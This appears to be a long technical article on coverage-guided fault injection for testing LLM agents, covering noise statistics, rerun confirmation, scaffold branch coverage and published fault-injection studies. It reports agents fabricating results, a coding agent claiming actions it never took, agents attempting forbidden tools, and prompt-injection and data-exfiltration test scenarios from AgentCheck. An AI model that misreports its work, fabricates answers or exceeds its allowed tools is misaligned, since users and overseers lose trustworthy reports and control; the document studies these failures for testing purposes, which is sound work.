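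The departures rarely repeat, either. If the agent has four tools and picks one of the other three when it departs, there are 120 different sequences with exactly one departure and 7,020 with two. Any particular sequence with one departure has a probability of about 0.0023, so 20 baseline runs have a 4% chance of including it. A search guided by exact sequences would count most of these runs as new.

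Sampling noise affects consecutive pairs much less. Twenty runs of 40 steps contain 780 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a pair that makes up 1% of them would be missing from all 20 runs with probability 0.0004. Rare pairs remain a problem, since one that makes up 0.1% would be missing with probability 0.46. But there are at most 24 pairs to find, including the start and end markers, so repeated runs eventually stop producing new ones. Yagubyan's data also support using pairs, since runs with different sequences often shared most of their tool names and differed by a small reordering.

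Even the coarsest signature, whether the run passed or failed, isn't fully stable. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) ran three models twice on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. The models had the same outcome both times on 84%, 80% and 88% of the tasks.

A search can also remove some noise by ignoring everything before the fault. A fault at step 30 can't have affected steps 1 to 29, so any novelty there is noise. In the 40-step example, the remaining ten steps would follow the usual sequence with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. Earlier noise can still affect these steps, because an agent that departed from the usual sequence early may reach the fault in an unusual position.

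### Measuring divergence over later turns

Counting distinct sequences treats a run that differs in one call the same as a run that differs in thirty. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, instead measure how much two runs from the same starting point disagree as they go on. Their measure, RSD, is the expected value of:

*d*₀ + *γd*₁ + *γ*²*d*₂ + …

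Here *d* is the disagreement between the two runs' actions at each turn. It is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 0.5 if the relationship is unclear, and 1 if they contradict each other. GPT-4.1 labels the pairs of actions. The discount *γ*, which the team set to 0.8, gives later turns less weight.

On this measure, where a higher score means less consistency, Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.672 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, and 0.873 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The team attributes the difference to small early disagreements that grow over a long conversation. These runs used a temperature of zero, so a tester can't eliminate false novelty by lowering the temperature alone. Arithmetic rounding, hardware differences and variation in the replies a model receives can still change its choices.

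RSD compares actions by turn number and never realigns the runs, so in a fault search a harmless reordering can score higher than a fault. Abichandani and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and the flight and then the hotel in another. Both turns count as contradictions, for a total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The refund agent would score the same 1.8 for reading the policy before looking up the order. Fault B's $80 refund comes in the third turn, so it adds only 0.64. Even if the email and the closing message also contradict the baseline, the total is about 1.6.

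Tool calls may not need a judge model, because a program that checked for an exact match would give nearly the same answers. GPT-4.1 labelled 97.6% of identical calls as equivalent, 93.9% of calls to the same tool with different arguments as contradictions, and every pair of calls to different tools as a contradiction.

Testers may find the small neural network that the team trained to predict RSD from the conversation so far more useful. Once trained, it gives an estimate at any turn without further runs. A search could use it to inject faults where the agent normally behaves predictably, which would make a real effect easier to recognise. However, the network may need retraining for each new domain, and its training data for the airline tasks came from 30 runs on each of 13 tasks.

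### Estimating false novelty from baseline runs

A fault search needs a more specific number: the probability that a run with no fault produces a signature the search hasn't seen. A formula from fuzzing statistics supplies it. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats a fuzzer as an ecologist sampling a rainforest, with each program path as a species. To estimate the probability that the next input belongs to an undiscovered species, he uses the Good-Turing estimator:

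*f*₁ ÷ *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing an image library with AFL. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was therefore 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. The obvious alternative measure, the time since the last new path, sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

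For an agent, the tester applies the formula to baseline runs. Suppose the refund agent takes its usual route in 11 of 20 runs, reads the policy first in three, and produces a different new signature in each of the other six. The estimated false-novelty rate is 6/20 = 0.30, because each of those six runs would have been new if it had come last, and none of the other 14 would.

A high figure is a reason to continue fuzzing, because there are more paths to find, but in baseline runs it measures noise. If the search tried 30 faults that had no effect, up to about nine would look like discoveries.

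Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error after *n* runs is below 1/*n*, which for 20 runs guarantees only a typical error below about 0.22. With 100 runs the limit falls to 0.10, but that would use up an entire budget like VeriGrey's.

Böhme's framework assumes that the same input always produces the same species, which isn't true of an agent. He suggests treating a program's random choices as part of its input, which makes each baseline run a fresh random input. He also assumes that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant. This isn't true of a fuzzer that keeps changing its corpus, but it is true of baseline runs because nothing changes between them. The baseline rate may not apply to runs with faults, though, because an agent recovering from an error often takes more steps, which adds noise.

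The formula also needs a small change for signals that produce several items per run, such as pairs. Böhme divides the number of items that occurred in only one run by the total number of items recorded across all runs. If 20 runs yield 100 pairs in total and four of those pairs occurred in only one run, the result is 0.04. But a search keeps or discards whole runs, so the relevant rate is the share of runs that contain at least one such pair. If the four pairs came from three different runs, that rate is 3/20, or 0.15.

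### Confirming a discovery with reruns

Once a fault produces a new signature, the search can inject the same fault again and see whether the signature comes back. One possible rule is to keep the fault only if the signature appears in at least two of five reruns. If the signature appears with probability *p* in each rerun, the fault passes with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that the signature appears in none of the runs and in exactly one. A noise signature with *p* = 0.05 passes 2.3% of the time, and a real effect with *p* = 0.6 passes 91% of the time.

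The difference is large because false novelty usually comes from many rare signatures. The rate of 0.30 in the example might come from six unseen signatures with a probability of 0.05 each. A fault with no effect then has a 30% chance of looking new and, if it does, a 2.3% chance of passing the reruns, so it enters the corpus 0.7% of the time.

The rule works only if the same signature has to appear again. If any unseen signature counted, each rerun would succeed with probability 0.30, and 47% of the noise would pass.

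This requirement rules out exact sequences in long runs. Suppose a fault always makes the agent repeat a call, but the rest of its 40 steps vary as before. The exact sequence returns in at most 13% of reruns, so the fault usually fails the check even though the repeated call occurs every time. A check for the new pair that the repeated call creates would always pass. Reruns therefore work best when the search checks for one coarse item and ignores the rest of the run.

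Baseline runs catch frequent noise, and reruns filter out most of the rarer noise that gets past them. A signature that appears in 20% of runs by chance would pass the reruns 26% of the time, but 20 baseline runs have only a 1% chance of missing it. A signature that appears in 5% of runs escapes the baseline runs 36% of the time, but the reruns then usually reject it. A real effect that appears in only 20% of runs also passes the reruns just 26% of the time, so the rule would usually miss an agent that issues a double refund after one timeout in five, a fault well worth catching.

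The extra runs add up quickly:

- With a false-novelty rate of 0.30, each fault costs 1 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.5 runs on average, before counting the reruns of real discoveries.
- With a budget of 100 runs, 20 of them baseline runs, the search can try 32 faults.
- With a false-novelty rate of 0.05, each fault costs 1.25 runs, and the search can try 64.

Cutting the noise this far halves the cost of trying each fault, so the same budget covers twice as many. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so five reruns would cost $25 to $75 for every new signature.

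### Stopping the reruns early

The simplest way to save runs is to stop once the result is certain, which happens after two appearances or four absences. The sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, is more flexible. AgentAssay uses it to check whether an agent's pass rate has dropped.

In AgentAssay, the test keeps a running score to decide whether the pass rate is at least *θ* or at most *θ* − *δ*. Each passing trial adds ln((*θ* − *δ*)/*θ*), a negative number, and each failing trial adds ln((1 − *θ* + *δ*)/(1 − *θ*)). Testing ends when the score falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)) or rises to ln((1 − *β*)/*α*), where *α* is the acceptable rate of false alarms and *β* the acceptable rate of missed drops. With *θ* = 0.90, *δ* = 0.10, *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.10, an agent that passes every trial passes the test after 20 trials, and one that fails every trial fails the test after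 five.

The same method can confirm signatures. The hypotheses are now that the signature appears with probability 0.05 (noise) or 0.6 (a real effect). Each appearance adds ln(0.6/0.05) = 2.48 to the running total, and each absence adds ln(0.4/0.95) = −0.87. With the same error rates as before, the search keeps the fault if the total reaches 2.89 and discards it if the total falls to −2.25. It therefore discards a fault after three absences at the start and keeps one after two appearances in the first four reruns. Other sequences take more than four reruns.

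| Rule | Noise kept | Real effects kept | Average reruns for noise | Average reruns for real effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five, all five run | 2.3% | 91% | 5 | 5 |
| Two of five, stopped when certain | 2.3% | 91% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Sequential test | 1.6% | 93% | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The sequential test makes slightly fewer errors and needs fewer reruns for noise, but the saving compared with five reruns is only about 30%. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78%, much larger because his fixed-size test used 100 trials. That test cost an average of $0.287, while the sequential test used 22 trials and cost $0.064. Every trial in this experiment passed, which is the easiest possible case for the sequential test. The trials were also short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model. The full study took 7,605 trials and cost $227.

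Bhardwaj describes 250 independent repetitions of the fixed-size test. These would need 25,000 trials, over three times the study's total, so the repetitions presumably reused trials.

### Behavioural fingerprints

AgentAssay also saves trials by getting more information from each one. It reduces each trajectory to a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which cover how often the agent used each tool, the length and structure of the run, the length and complexity of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost. Hotelling's *T*² test then checks whether the average fingerprints of two groups of runs differ by more than chance would explain.

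This method compares groups of runs instead of assigning items to single runs, so it isn't a coverage signal in the usual sense. A search could still use it to confirm a fault's effect by comparing the fault's reruns with the baseline runs. It would suit effects that change the general shape of a run without producing the same signature twice.

The evidence for fingerprints is poor, however. Adding them to the sequential test cut the average from 22 trials to 20.3 and the cost to $0.059. Bhardwaj reports that they detected behavioural changes 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), while pass/fail testing detected none. But he hadn't deliberately changed the agents' behaviour, and he leaves experiments with known regressions to a later version. Without a known change, nobody can tell a detection from a false alarm, which is essential in a fault search. A fair evaluation would compare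 two groups of baseline runs and count how often the test found a difference.

AgentAssay reports its largest saving, a cost of zero, for analysing stored trajectories without running the agent again. A search can't do this for a fault it has never tried, but it can store its baseline runs and reuse them for every fault on the same task. The 20 runs in the example are therefore needed only once per task, as long as the agent stays the same.

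Fingerprints would also miss some faults. Fault A adds a refund call, which changes the tool frequencies and the length of the run. Fault B changes neither, and since the fingerprint doesn't include arguments, the $80 refund could show up only if the closing message happened to be longer or shorter than usual.

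## Measurements of scaffold code: error-handling branches and declared workflow paths

Sampling noise affects the scaffold less than it affects the list of tool calls. If the refund agent reads the policy before looking up the order, the sequence of tool names is new, but the scaffold still parses each tool call, runs the tool and passes back the result. A signal based on scaffold branches therefore stays the same after this harmless change, but it also stays the same after many changes that matter.

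### How a tool records branches

Xiong and colleagues used Coverage.py for the Python agents in their study. The package records each line that runs, together with the line that ran just before it. Its documentation page *Branch coverage measurement* gives the example of a function whose second line is an `if`. Line 3 runs next if the condition is true, and execution jumps to line 4 if it is false. A test that tries only a true condition runs every line but never produces the pair (2, 4), so the tool reports a missing branch.

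In a fault search, each pair would be one item. The tester should limit the recording to the scaffold's own files, or the first use of any library will look like a discovery.

Coverage.py does not record decisions made within a single line. For example, Python programmers often write code like `args = call.args or {}`, which substitutes an empty dictionary if the model left out the arguments. Coverage.py records the same line pairs whether or not the substitution happens, so a scaffold that handles errors this way will seem to have fewer error paths than it has.

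### Which error paths a fault can reach

OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a typical set of error paths. The scaffold raises an exception if the model produces malformed JSON (the text format for tool calls) or if the run exceeds its turn limit. A developer can register a fallback that returns a prepared message instead of raising the turn-limit exception. A slow tool raises a timeout exception only if the developer has configured it to. The scaffold also retries automatically when the server reports that a conversation is locked.

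Some of these paths are much easier to reach with a tool fault than others.

| Error path | What triggers it | Tool fault that could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A tool takes too long | A delay longer than the limit |
| Retry | A call fails in a way the scaffold treats as temporary | A brief outage |
| Budget limit | The run uses up its turns, money or context | An error that never clears, or an enormous result |
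| Fallback | Retries or turns run out | An outage that outlasts them |
| Parse error | The model's reply has the wrong format | Garbled data that the model copies into its next call |
| Unknown tool | The model requests a tool that doesn't exist | An error message that mentions another tool |

The last two depend on what the model writes, so a tool fault can only make them more likely.

Bugs in real agents can be triggered indirectly, through the model's replies or the size of tool results. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Gemini-CLI, Google's coding agent. The model sometimes returned an empty reply, often after a tool had loaded a large set of files, and the scaffold dropped the user's latest request and carried on. The developers later added automatic retries, with an error message if they all fail. In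 another case, an agent built with the CrewAI framework needed one database record but retrieved ten thousand, which made the next request to the model too long and crashed the agent. A search that varied the size of tool results might have found both bugs.

### The same code for every tool

A short example scaffold printed by Xiong and colleagues illustrates Zhang and colleagues' objection to branch coverage. For each tool call in the model's reply, the code looks up the tool's name in a table, decodes the arguments and runs the function it finds. The same three lines handle every tool, so `find_order` and `issue_refund` take the same path through them. Zhang and colleagues chose tool sequences for VeriGrey for this reason.

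The objection is slightly too strong if the measured program includes the tools' own code, because the first call to `issue_refund` runs lines that `find_order` does not. But measuring that code adds little more than the tools-used signal and any branches inside the tools, and the refund agent's baseline run exhausted the tools-used signal immediately. If the tools run on someone else's server, it adds nothing.

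Branches are even less useful when the model says something false. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported to a user that it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. Chen and colleagues note that the user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls. The scaffold handled the report as an ordinary final message. The scaffold also fails to detect the shortened policy in fault B for the same reason.

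### Bugs in the scaffold itself

Branch coverage makes more sense for finding bugs in the scaffold. Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from Codex, Gemini-CLI, CrewAI and LangChain. In 255 of them (8.4%), a particular reply from the model caused the scaffold to malfunction.

| Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 108 |
| Crash, or a session the user can't continue | 71 |
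| Raw error message in place of normal output | 34 |
| Retry loop | 33 |
| Hang | 9 |

A fault's symptom often depends on the scaffold's error handling. When a model supplied an unexpected argument to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, because its code tends to pass Python exceptions up the call stack. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model so it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. CrewAI displayed a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases. A branch signature includes the code that catches the bad argument, which a log of the model's requests omits.

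Branches can also provide the intermediate steps that a guided search needs to reach a fault. In one Codex bug, a shell command started a second process and then timed out. The scaffold killed the main process but not the second one, which kept the output channel open, so Codex waited forever. A guided search could have saved a run with an ordinary timeout because it reached the timeout branch, then varied the command's duration and location, and perhaps hit a process that outlived the timeout in this way.

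The silent errors are harder to detect from scaffold coverage. Of the 108, 54 began with the model ignoring an instruction and 18 with it making a false statement. In both situations the model usually returns well-formed text, which doesn't trigger a different branch in the scaffold. Some silent errors do involve unusual code, though. In another Codex case, the scaffold automatically shortened a long conversation and left out the agent's earlier file edits. The agent then made a fresh plan as if it had just started. Shortening a conversation is a distinct step in the scaffold, so a search would detect the first run that triggered it, but it would still need an oracle to detect that the agent had lost its place.

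These numbers don't measure what share of all agent failures branch coverage would help to find, because Chen and colleagues selected only bugs in which the scaffold played a part, and only from reports that had attracted some discussion.

### How much of the scaffold developers test

Xiong and colleagues measured how much of this code the developers' own tests reach in ten open-source agents. They concentrated on what they call LLM-dependent harness code, "harness" being their word for the scaffold. If *S* is the set of statements that call the model, a scaffold statement *h* belongs to this code when:

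there is some *s* in *S* such that *h* depends on *s*, directly or through other statements

The dependence can be through data, as when *h* decodes arguments that the model wrote, or through control, as when *h* runs only if the model requested a tool. In the example scaffold, the loop over tool calls has this dependence, but the function that sets up a session folder doesn't. On average, code with this dependence accounted for 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches.

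The developers' tests ran 44.27% of the code's lines and 41.18% of its branches on average. Xiong and colleagues also ran mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to the program's own code rather than injecting faults into its environment. Each change produces a "mutant", and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one previously passing test fail. The average score was 33.60%.

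The agents differed enormously. In the table, the number in brackets is the agent's rank in that column.

| Agent | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Mutation score ÷ line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 83.09% (1) | 70.94% (1) | 0.76 (4) |
| Roo Code | 62.18% (2) | 60.86% (2) | 0.89 (2) |
| OpenHands | 53.42% (3) | 41.66% (4) | 0.76 (5) |
| OpenClaw | 50.55% (4) | 53.18% (3) | 0.94 (1) |
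| Aider | 48.93% (5) | 35.10% (5) | 0.65 (7) |
| SWE-agent | 44.15% (6) | 24.11% (7) | 0.54 (9) |
| PR-Agent | 25.76% (7) | 16.91% (8) | 0.62 (8) |
| Browser Use | 25.48% (8) | 25.23% (6) | 0.89 (3) |
| GPT Researcher | 11.49% (9) | 4.47% (9) | 0.42 (10) |
| RD-Agent | 6.73% (10) | 3.58% (10) | 0.66 (6) |

Branch coverage and mutation score put the agents in nearly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement, with 1 meaning identical orders. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents, the formula is:

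1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Five agents have different ranks in the two columns. Four differ by one place and Browser Use differs by two, so the squared differences add up to 8. The correlation is 1 − 48/990 = 0.95.

Part of this apparently strong link between branch coverage and fault detection is automatic, because a test can't catch a mutant on a line it never runs. A test suite that runs 5% of the code will therefore have a very low mutation score. Xiong and colleagues report that the tests never executed 38.36% of the mutants and executed another 25.92% without detecting them.

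A rough correction is to divide each mutation score by line coverage, as in the last column. If mutants are spread evenly over the lines, this gives the share of *executed* mutants that the tests caught. This share has a rank correlation of 0.53 with branch coverage. Two unrelated rankings of ten agents would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight. Ten agents are too few to rule out a real link, but most of the 0.95 correlation seems to come from whether the tests reached the code.

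Error handling was among the least tested parts of the model-dependent code. Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 conditions from this code, 51 of which dealt with error recovery. The tests tried every outcome for only nine of those 51, compared with 63 of 165 conditions that handled tool calls. This is probably because a tool call follows a fixed format that a developer can easily imitate, while an error-recovery condition may depend on everything the agent did earlier in the run.

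Fault injection could help here, because a real agent run creates that history by itself. To test the third retry in a long conversation, a tester can make the tool fail three times in a live run instead of constructing the conversation by hand.

### HarnessTester

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model (GPT-5-mini) to write tests for model-dependent code that existing tests don't reach. It repeatedly picks uncovered code from a coverage report and writes a test aimed at it.

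Such tests often fail for uninteresting reasons because they break assumptions that parts of a scaffold make about each other, such as that a tool result refers to the call that produced it. Xiong and colleagues call these contracts. HarnessTester prompts the model to respect them and gives it a retrieval tool to look up how the scaffold defines the objects it needs. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised branch coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25 percentage points, about twice the gain of a version without this support.

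The first bug-finding experiment used 250 bugs that the agents' developers had already fixed. A technique counted as detecting a bug if it generated a test that failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and a manual check confirmed that the test exposed that bug.

| Technique | Bugs detected | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
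| Best general-purpose test generators | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

This large improvement isn't evidence for coverage guidance, because every technique received the bug's location in advance and none had to find it by exploring new branches. The ablation removed contract support, and no version omitted coverage. The gap between 43 and 15 shows the value of putting the scaffold into a realistic state. Even with that help and the right location, HarnessTester missed 207 of the 250 bugs, so reaching the right function is often not enough to find the bug.

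In a second experiment, HarnessTester tested 100 functions in each of 11 current codebases without being told where any bugs were. It found 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers have confirmed 69 of those. Another 11 were in Roo Code, which had closed its bug tracker, so nobody could report them. The tests cost $81.64 in total, or 67 cents per bug.

One of the new bugs shows that a test can cover a branch without exposing a fault in it. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, removes passwords and similar secrets before saving its history. When it finds a list, it cleans any text or dictionaries inside and copies everything else unchanged. This is harmless for a number, but if the list contains another list with a secret in it, the secret ends up in the saved file. Both inputs take the same branch, so branch coverage would not guide a search to try the nested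 list once it had tried the number.

HarnessTester also tests individual functions with a stand-in for the model, rather than whole agent runs with injected faults. This is probably the better method for parse errors and unknown tools, since a generated test can supply the bad reply directly.

### Declared workflows

Besides their code, systems with several agents often have a declared structure that specifies which tools each agent may use and which agents it may pass a conversation to. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* counts each reachable agent, each permitted or restricted pair of agent and tool, and each delegation from one agent to another as an item to cover. A restricted pair counts as exercised only if the record shows that something tested the restriction, such as an attempted call or a refusal. The absence of a call is not enough on its own.

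In an airline example, one agent sorts requests, one answers common questions and one changes seats. These three agents, two permitted pairs, four restricted pairs and four delegations make up 13 items. The full study covered ten workflows with 403 items, 248 of them restricted pairs. For each permitted pair and delegation, GPT-4.1-mini had up to five attempts to write a user request meant to trigger it, with feedback after each attempt.

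According to the results for each workflow, the requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted pairs and 31 of 41 delegations. The paper's abstract gives different totals, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48. Most misses involved a target several delegations away, agents with overlapping roles, or items that the test program couldn't call. One investment workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 missed pairs, many of them delegations that the extraction program had listed as tools. As with ordinary code, a declared item may be unreachable, so a low score doesn't always mean poor testing.

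For the restricted pairs, the requests tempted agents to use forbidden tools. In 248 probes, agents attempted 23 forbidden calls across six of the ten workflows. All these figures come from single runs, so another run could give different totals.

These items suit a fault search in some ways. A program can read them from a log that names the agent behind each call, and there are few enough that most sampling noise doesn't affect them. A forbidden call is especially valuable because it is rare and close to being a failure. A broken tool might well lead an agent to try another agent's tool, although the study tested restrictions only with tempting requests and not with faults.

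The study injected faults into the airline agents' tools in a small separate trial by making the tools return either an error or malformed data. The agents called the right tool, finished without crashing and passed all four checks. But after receiving malformed data, an agent sometimes made up a plausible answer. Such a run involved the same agent, tool and delegations as a correct run, so it would have added nothing new to declared-workflow coverage.

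### Scripted models and traces

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), by Kohl, Kruse and colleagues from BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes how to make scaffold tests repeatable by combining three standard techniques. A trace records each operation in a turn, such as a call to the model or a tool, with its inputs and timing. A mock replaces the model with an object that returns prepared replies. Assertions then compare the trace with what the developer expected.

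One test covers an agent that helps drivers with their cars. The test uses prepared replies for the greeting and vehicle check, then calls the real model when the driver asks for winter tyres. It checks that the agent lists the available appointments and books the right one. It doesn't check the wording of the agent's answer, so developers can reuse the test in other languages.

A fault search could use this arrangement. For a fault at step 30 of a 40-step run, prepared replies for the first 29 steps would bring every run to the fault in the same state. Only the steps after the fault could then vary, and each run would need 29 fewer model calls. The prepared replies have to match the environment, however. If a tool creates a new random order number in each run, a prepared reply that mentions the number from an earlier run will cause a separate error.

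Kohl and colleagues report that traces and mocks helped their developers diagnose failures faster, but they didn't measure the benefit against development without them.

### Cost, noise and saturation

Recording branches adds little to an agent's running time. *SlipCover* (2023), a paper about a faster coverage tool, found that the Coverage.py of the time increased programs' running time by 30% to 260%, with a median of 140%. The new tool added at most 21%. These slowdowns apply only to the Python code, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. If the scaffold's own code takes two seconds of a one-minute run, a 140% slowdown adds 2.8 seconds.

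Coverage.py has a faster method for Python 3.12 and later that reports each line or branch only the first time it runs. This suits a search that only needs to detect whether a run reached anything new. But to confirm a discovery with reruns, the tester needs the complete record of each run, so they must start a fresh process every time.

The signal is also nearly deterministic, because ordinary code takes the same branches when given the same model replies, tool results and timing. With a live model, the signal varies only when the model does something that the scaffold handles differently. For example, if the model produces a malformed tool call in one run out of 100, twenty baseline runs have an 82% chance of missing it. If the malformed call then first appears after an injected fault, the search will wrongly attribute the new branch to the fault. This is still false novelty, but it is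 more useful than a reordered call, because the tester can save the malformed reply and use it to test the scaffold without the model. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Kohl and colleagues report how much branch signatures vary between repeated live runs, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Saturation is a bigger problem. The refund agent's scaffold has eight outcomes and its baseline run produces five, so the search can add at most three. Real scaffolds can be nearly as small. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a blog post about a minimal coding agent, lists four exceptions that control its loop: a badly formatted reply, a command that takes too long, a completed task, and a cost or step limit. Kohl and colleagues' driver assistant has 136 statements and 20 branches, and its tests miss one statement and six branches. *FLARE* (2026), a fuzzer for multi-agent systems, covered 94.2% of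 statements and 81.7% of branches in the applications it tested.

A scaffold the size of OpenClaw's has far more branches, but many of them belong to features that a given task never uses. Once a search has reached every branch it can, later runs cover no new branches and the signal stops guiding the search. Counting how often each branch runs, in coarse ranges like AFL's, would postpone this. A retry loop soon stops reaching new branches, but its counts keep rising, so the search could still distinguish a fault that causes two retries from one that causes twenty.

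## Fault-injection experiments: which signals respond when a tool fails

When a tool fails, an agent may call it again, try another tool, give up, or continue as if the call had succeeded. Each reaction changes different signals. Several teams have measured agents' reliability by injecting faults into their tools and comparing the results with fault-free runs. They did not set out to compare coverage signals, but their results show where the effects of a fault appear.

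### The same task with and without a fault

In a paired experiment, an agent attempts the same task once with a fault and once without. If nothing else changes, the fault must have caused any difference between the two runs.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) holds the tools constant by recording every tool response in the clean run. In the faulted run, it replays the recorded response to each matching call, except for the one response the tester chose to corrupt. If the agent makes a call that wasn't in the clean run, that call goes to the real tool.

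The model's behavior can still vary between runs. In Mazumder and Lia's experiments, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B passed 77 of 120 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 in a second batch, although both used the same faults and a temperature of zero. On server errors alone, it passed eight of ten the first time and five the second. These results suggest that Mazumder and Lia were too optimistic when they concluded, from identical verdicts in 36 repeated scenarios, that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, and a search still needs repeated baseline runs.

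### Errors and plausible wrong data

A loud fault gives the agent an error message, while a silent fault gives it wrong data that looks normal. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, counts an error as silent if the output has a valid format but wrong content and the tool raises no exception. The tool might return a wrong but very similar product, a changed number or an outdated record.

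AgentCheck has ten scenarios for each of twelve fault types. Mazumder and Lia ran them on five agent configurations, so each fault type has 50 runs.

| Group | Fault | Runs passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout | 43 |
| | Server error | 47 |
| | Permission denied | 44 |
| | Renamed or missing field | 50 |
| Data quality | Outdated value | 25 |
| | Two tools contradict each other | 26 |
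| | Answer to a different question | 23 |
| | Empty result with no error | 21 |
| Security | Hidden instruction in a response | 50 |
| | Hidden instruction in a tool's description | 46 |
| | Made-up fact | 49 |
| | Instruction to send user data elsewhere | 39 |

The agents passed 184 of 200 runs with tool-execution faults but 95 of 200 with data-quality faults. Every configuration did worst on data-quality faults, including the best one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 105 of its 120 scenarios overall.

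Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An agent passes a timeout scenario by acknowledging the error and not inventing a result, but it passes an outdated-data scenario only if it notices the problem without being alerted to it. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, and they advise treating the result as a hypothesis.

Iannillo found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, reported in *ChaosLLM* (2025), that gave three OpenAI models five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. The agent gave a confident wrong answer in 7 of 45 runs when a tool returned an obviously garbled result, and in 24 of 45 when the result was only slightly wrong. A search that varies a fault's content should therefore try small errors as well as large ones.

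Three cases from AgentCheck show how differently the signals can respond:

- **Permission denied:** In the clean run, DeepSeek created a file and finished in three steps. When the tool refused permission, it spent several more steps checking the folder and reading other files before it reported the problem. Both tool order and environment state would reveal this change.
- **Timeout:** A tool that checks the format of a scheduled job timed out. The Llama agent never received a result but told the user that the schedule was valid. The false claim was in the final answer, and nothing in the agent's later calls had to change.
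- **Outdated value:** Asked for India's current population, three of the five configurations gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Tool order needn't change here, and environment state can't, because the task only reads data. A tester would have to check the answer.

Mazumder and Lia's interface marks the first point where two runs diverge, but they don't report how often tool order changed across the 120 scenarios. They also tested a wrapper that retries failed calls automatically. It raised the Llama agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 but didn't help with outdated data. These retries don't appear in the agent's log of tool calls, but a scaffold-branch signal could record them.

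### Partial data and invented answers

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes an experiment with a real file system, databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 tasks under nine types of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. They gave the correct answer in 45.6% of these runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%. In the other 17.3%, they fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

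Fabrication was most common, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. To check that the returned content was responsible, the team changed only that content and kept the tool and the time of the fault the same.

| Tool response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

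This is good evidence that plausible partial data causes fabrication, at least in these four agents. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

Tool order would reveal little in such a case, because agents rarely repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data, as the 554 of 609 runs mentioned earlier show. When a tool denied access, they retried at least twice in 22% of runs, so tool order changes more often when the fault is explicit.

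Only a checker that has the correct figure can detect the fabrication from the final answer. Comparing the answer with the tool results isn't enough, because $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received. The team added a monitor that made this comparison, among other checks, and it reduced fabrication on partial data only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

Environment state would help when an agent writes its wrong total to a file, but the team graded only the final answers. One side experiment does show a change in state. Agents normally couldn't change the permissions of a file they had been denied access to. When the team lifted this restriction, DeepSeek V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. A snapshot would record a change like this only if it included file permissions as well as contents.

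### Faults in tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tool servers. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) put a program between the agent and the server to either inject faults or pass everything through unchanged. They based the mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public MCP projects. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed output, and 10% were delays or hangs. Nine in ten faults were permanent, so they also affected every later call.

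The experiment combined two models, three scaffolds, 25 tasks, three repetitions and three conditions, for 1,350 runs. A judge model scored task completion out of 10, and the average fell from 8.08 with unchanged responses to 3.23 with faults. But 93% of the faulted runs still finished, so a search that looked only for crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

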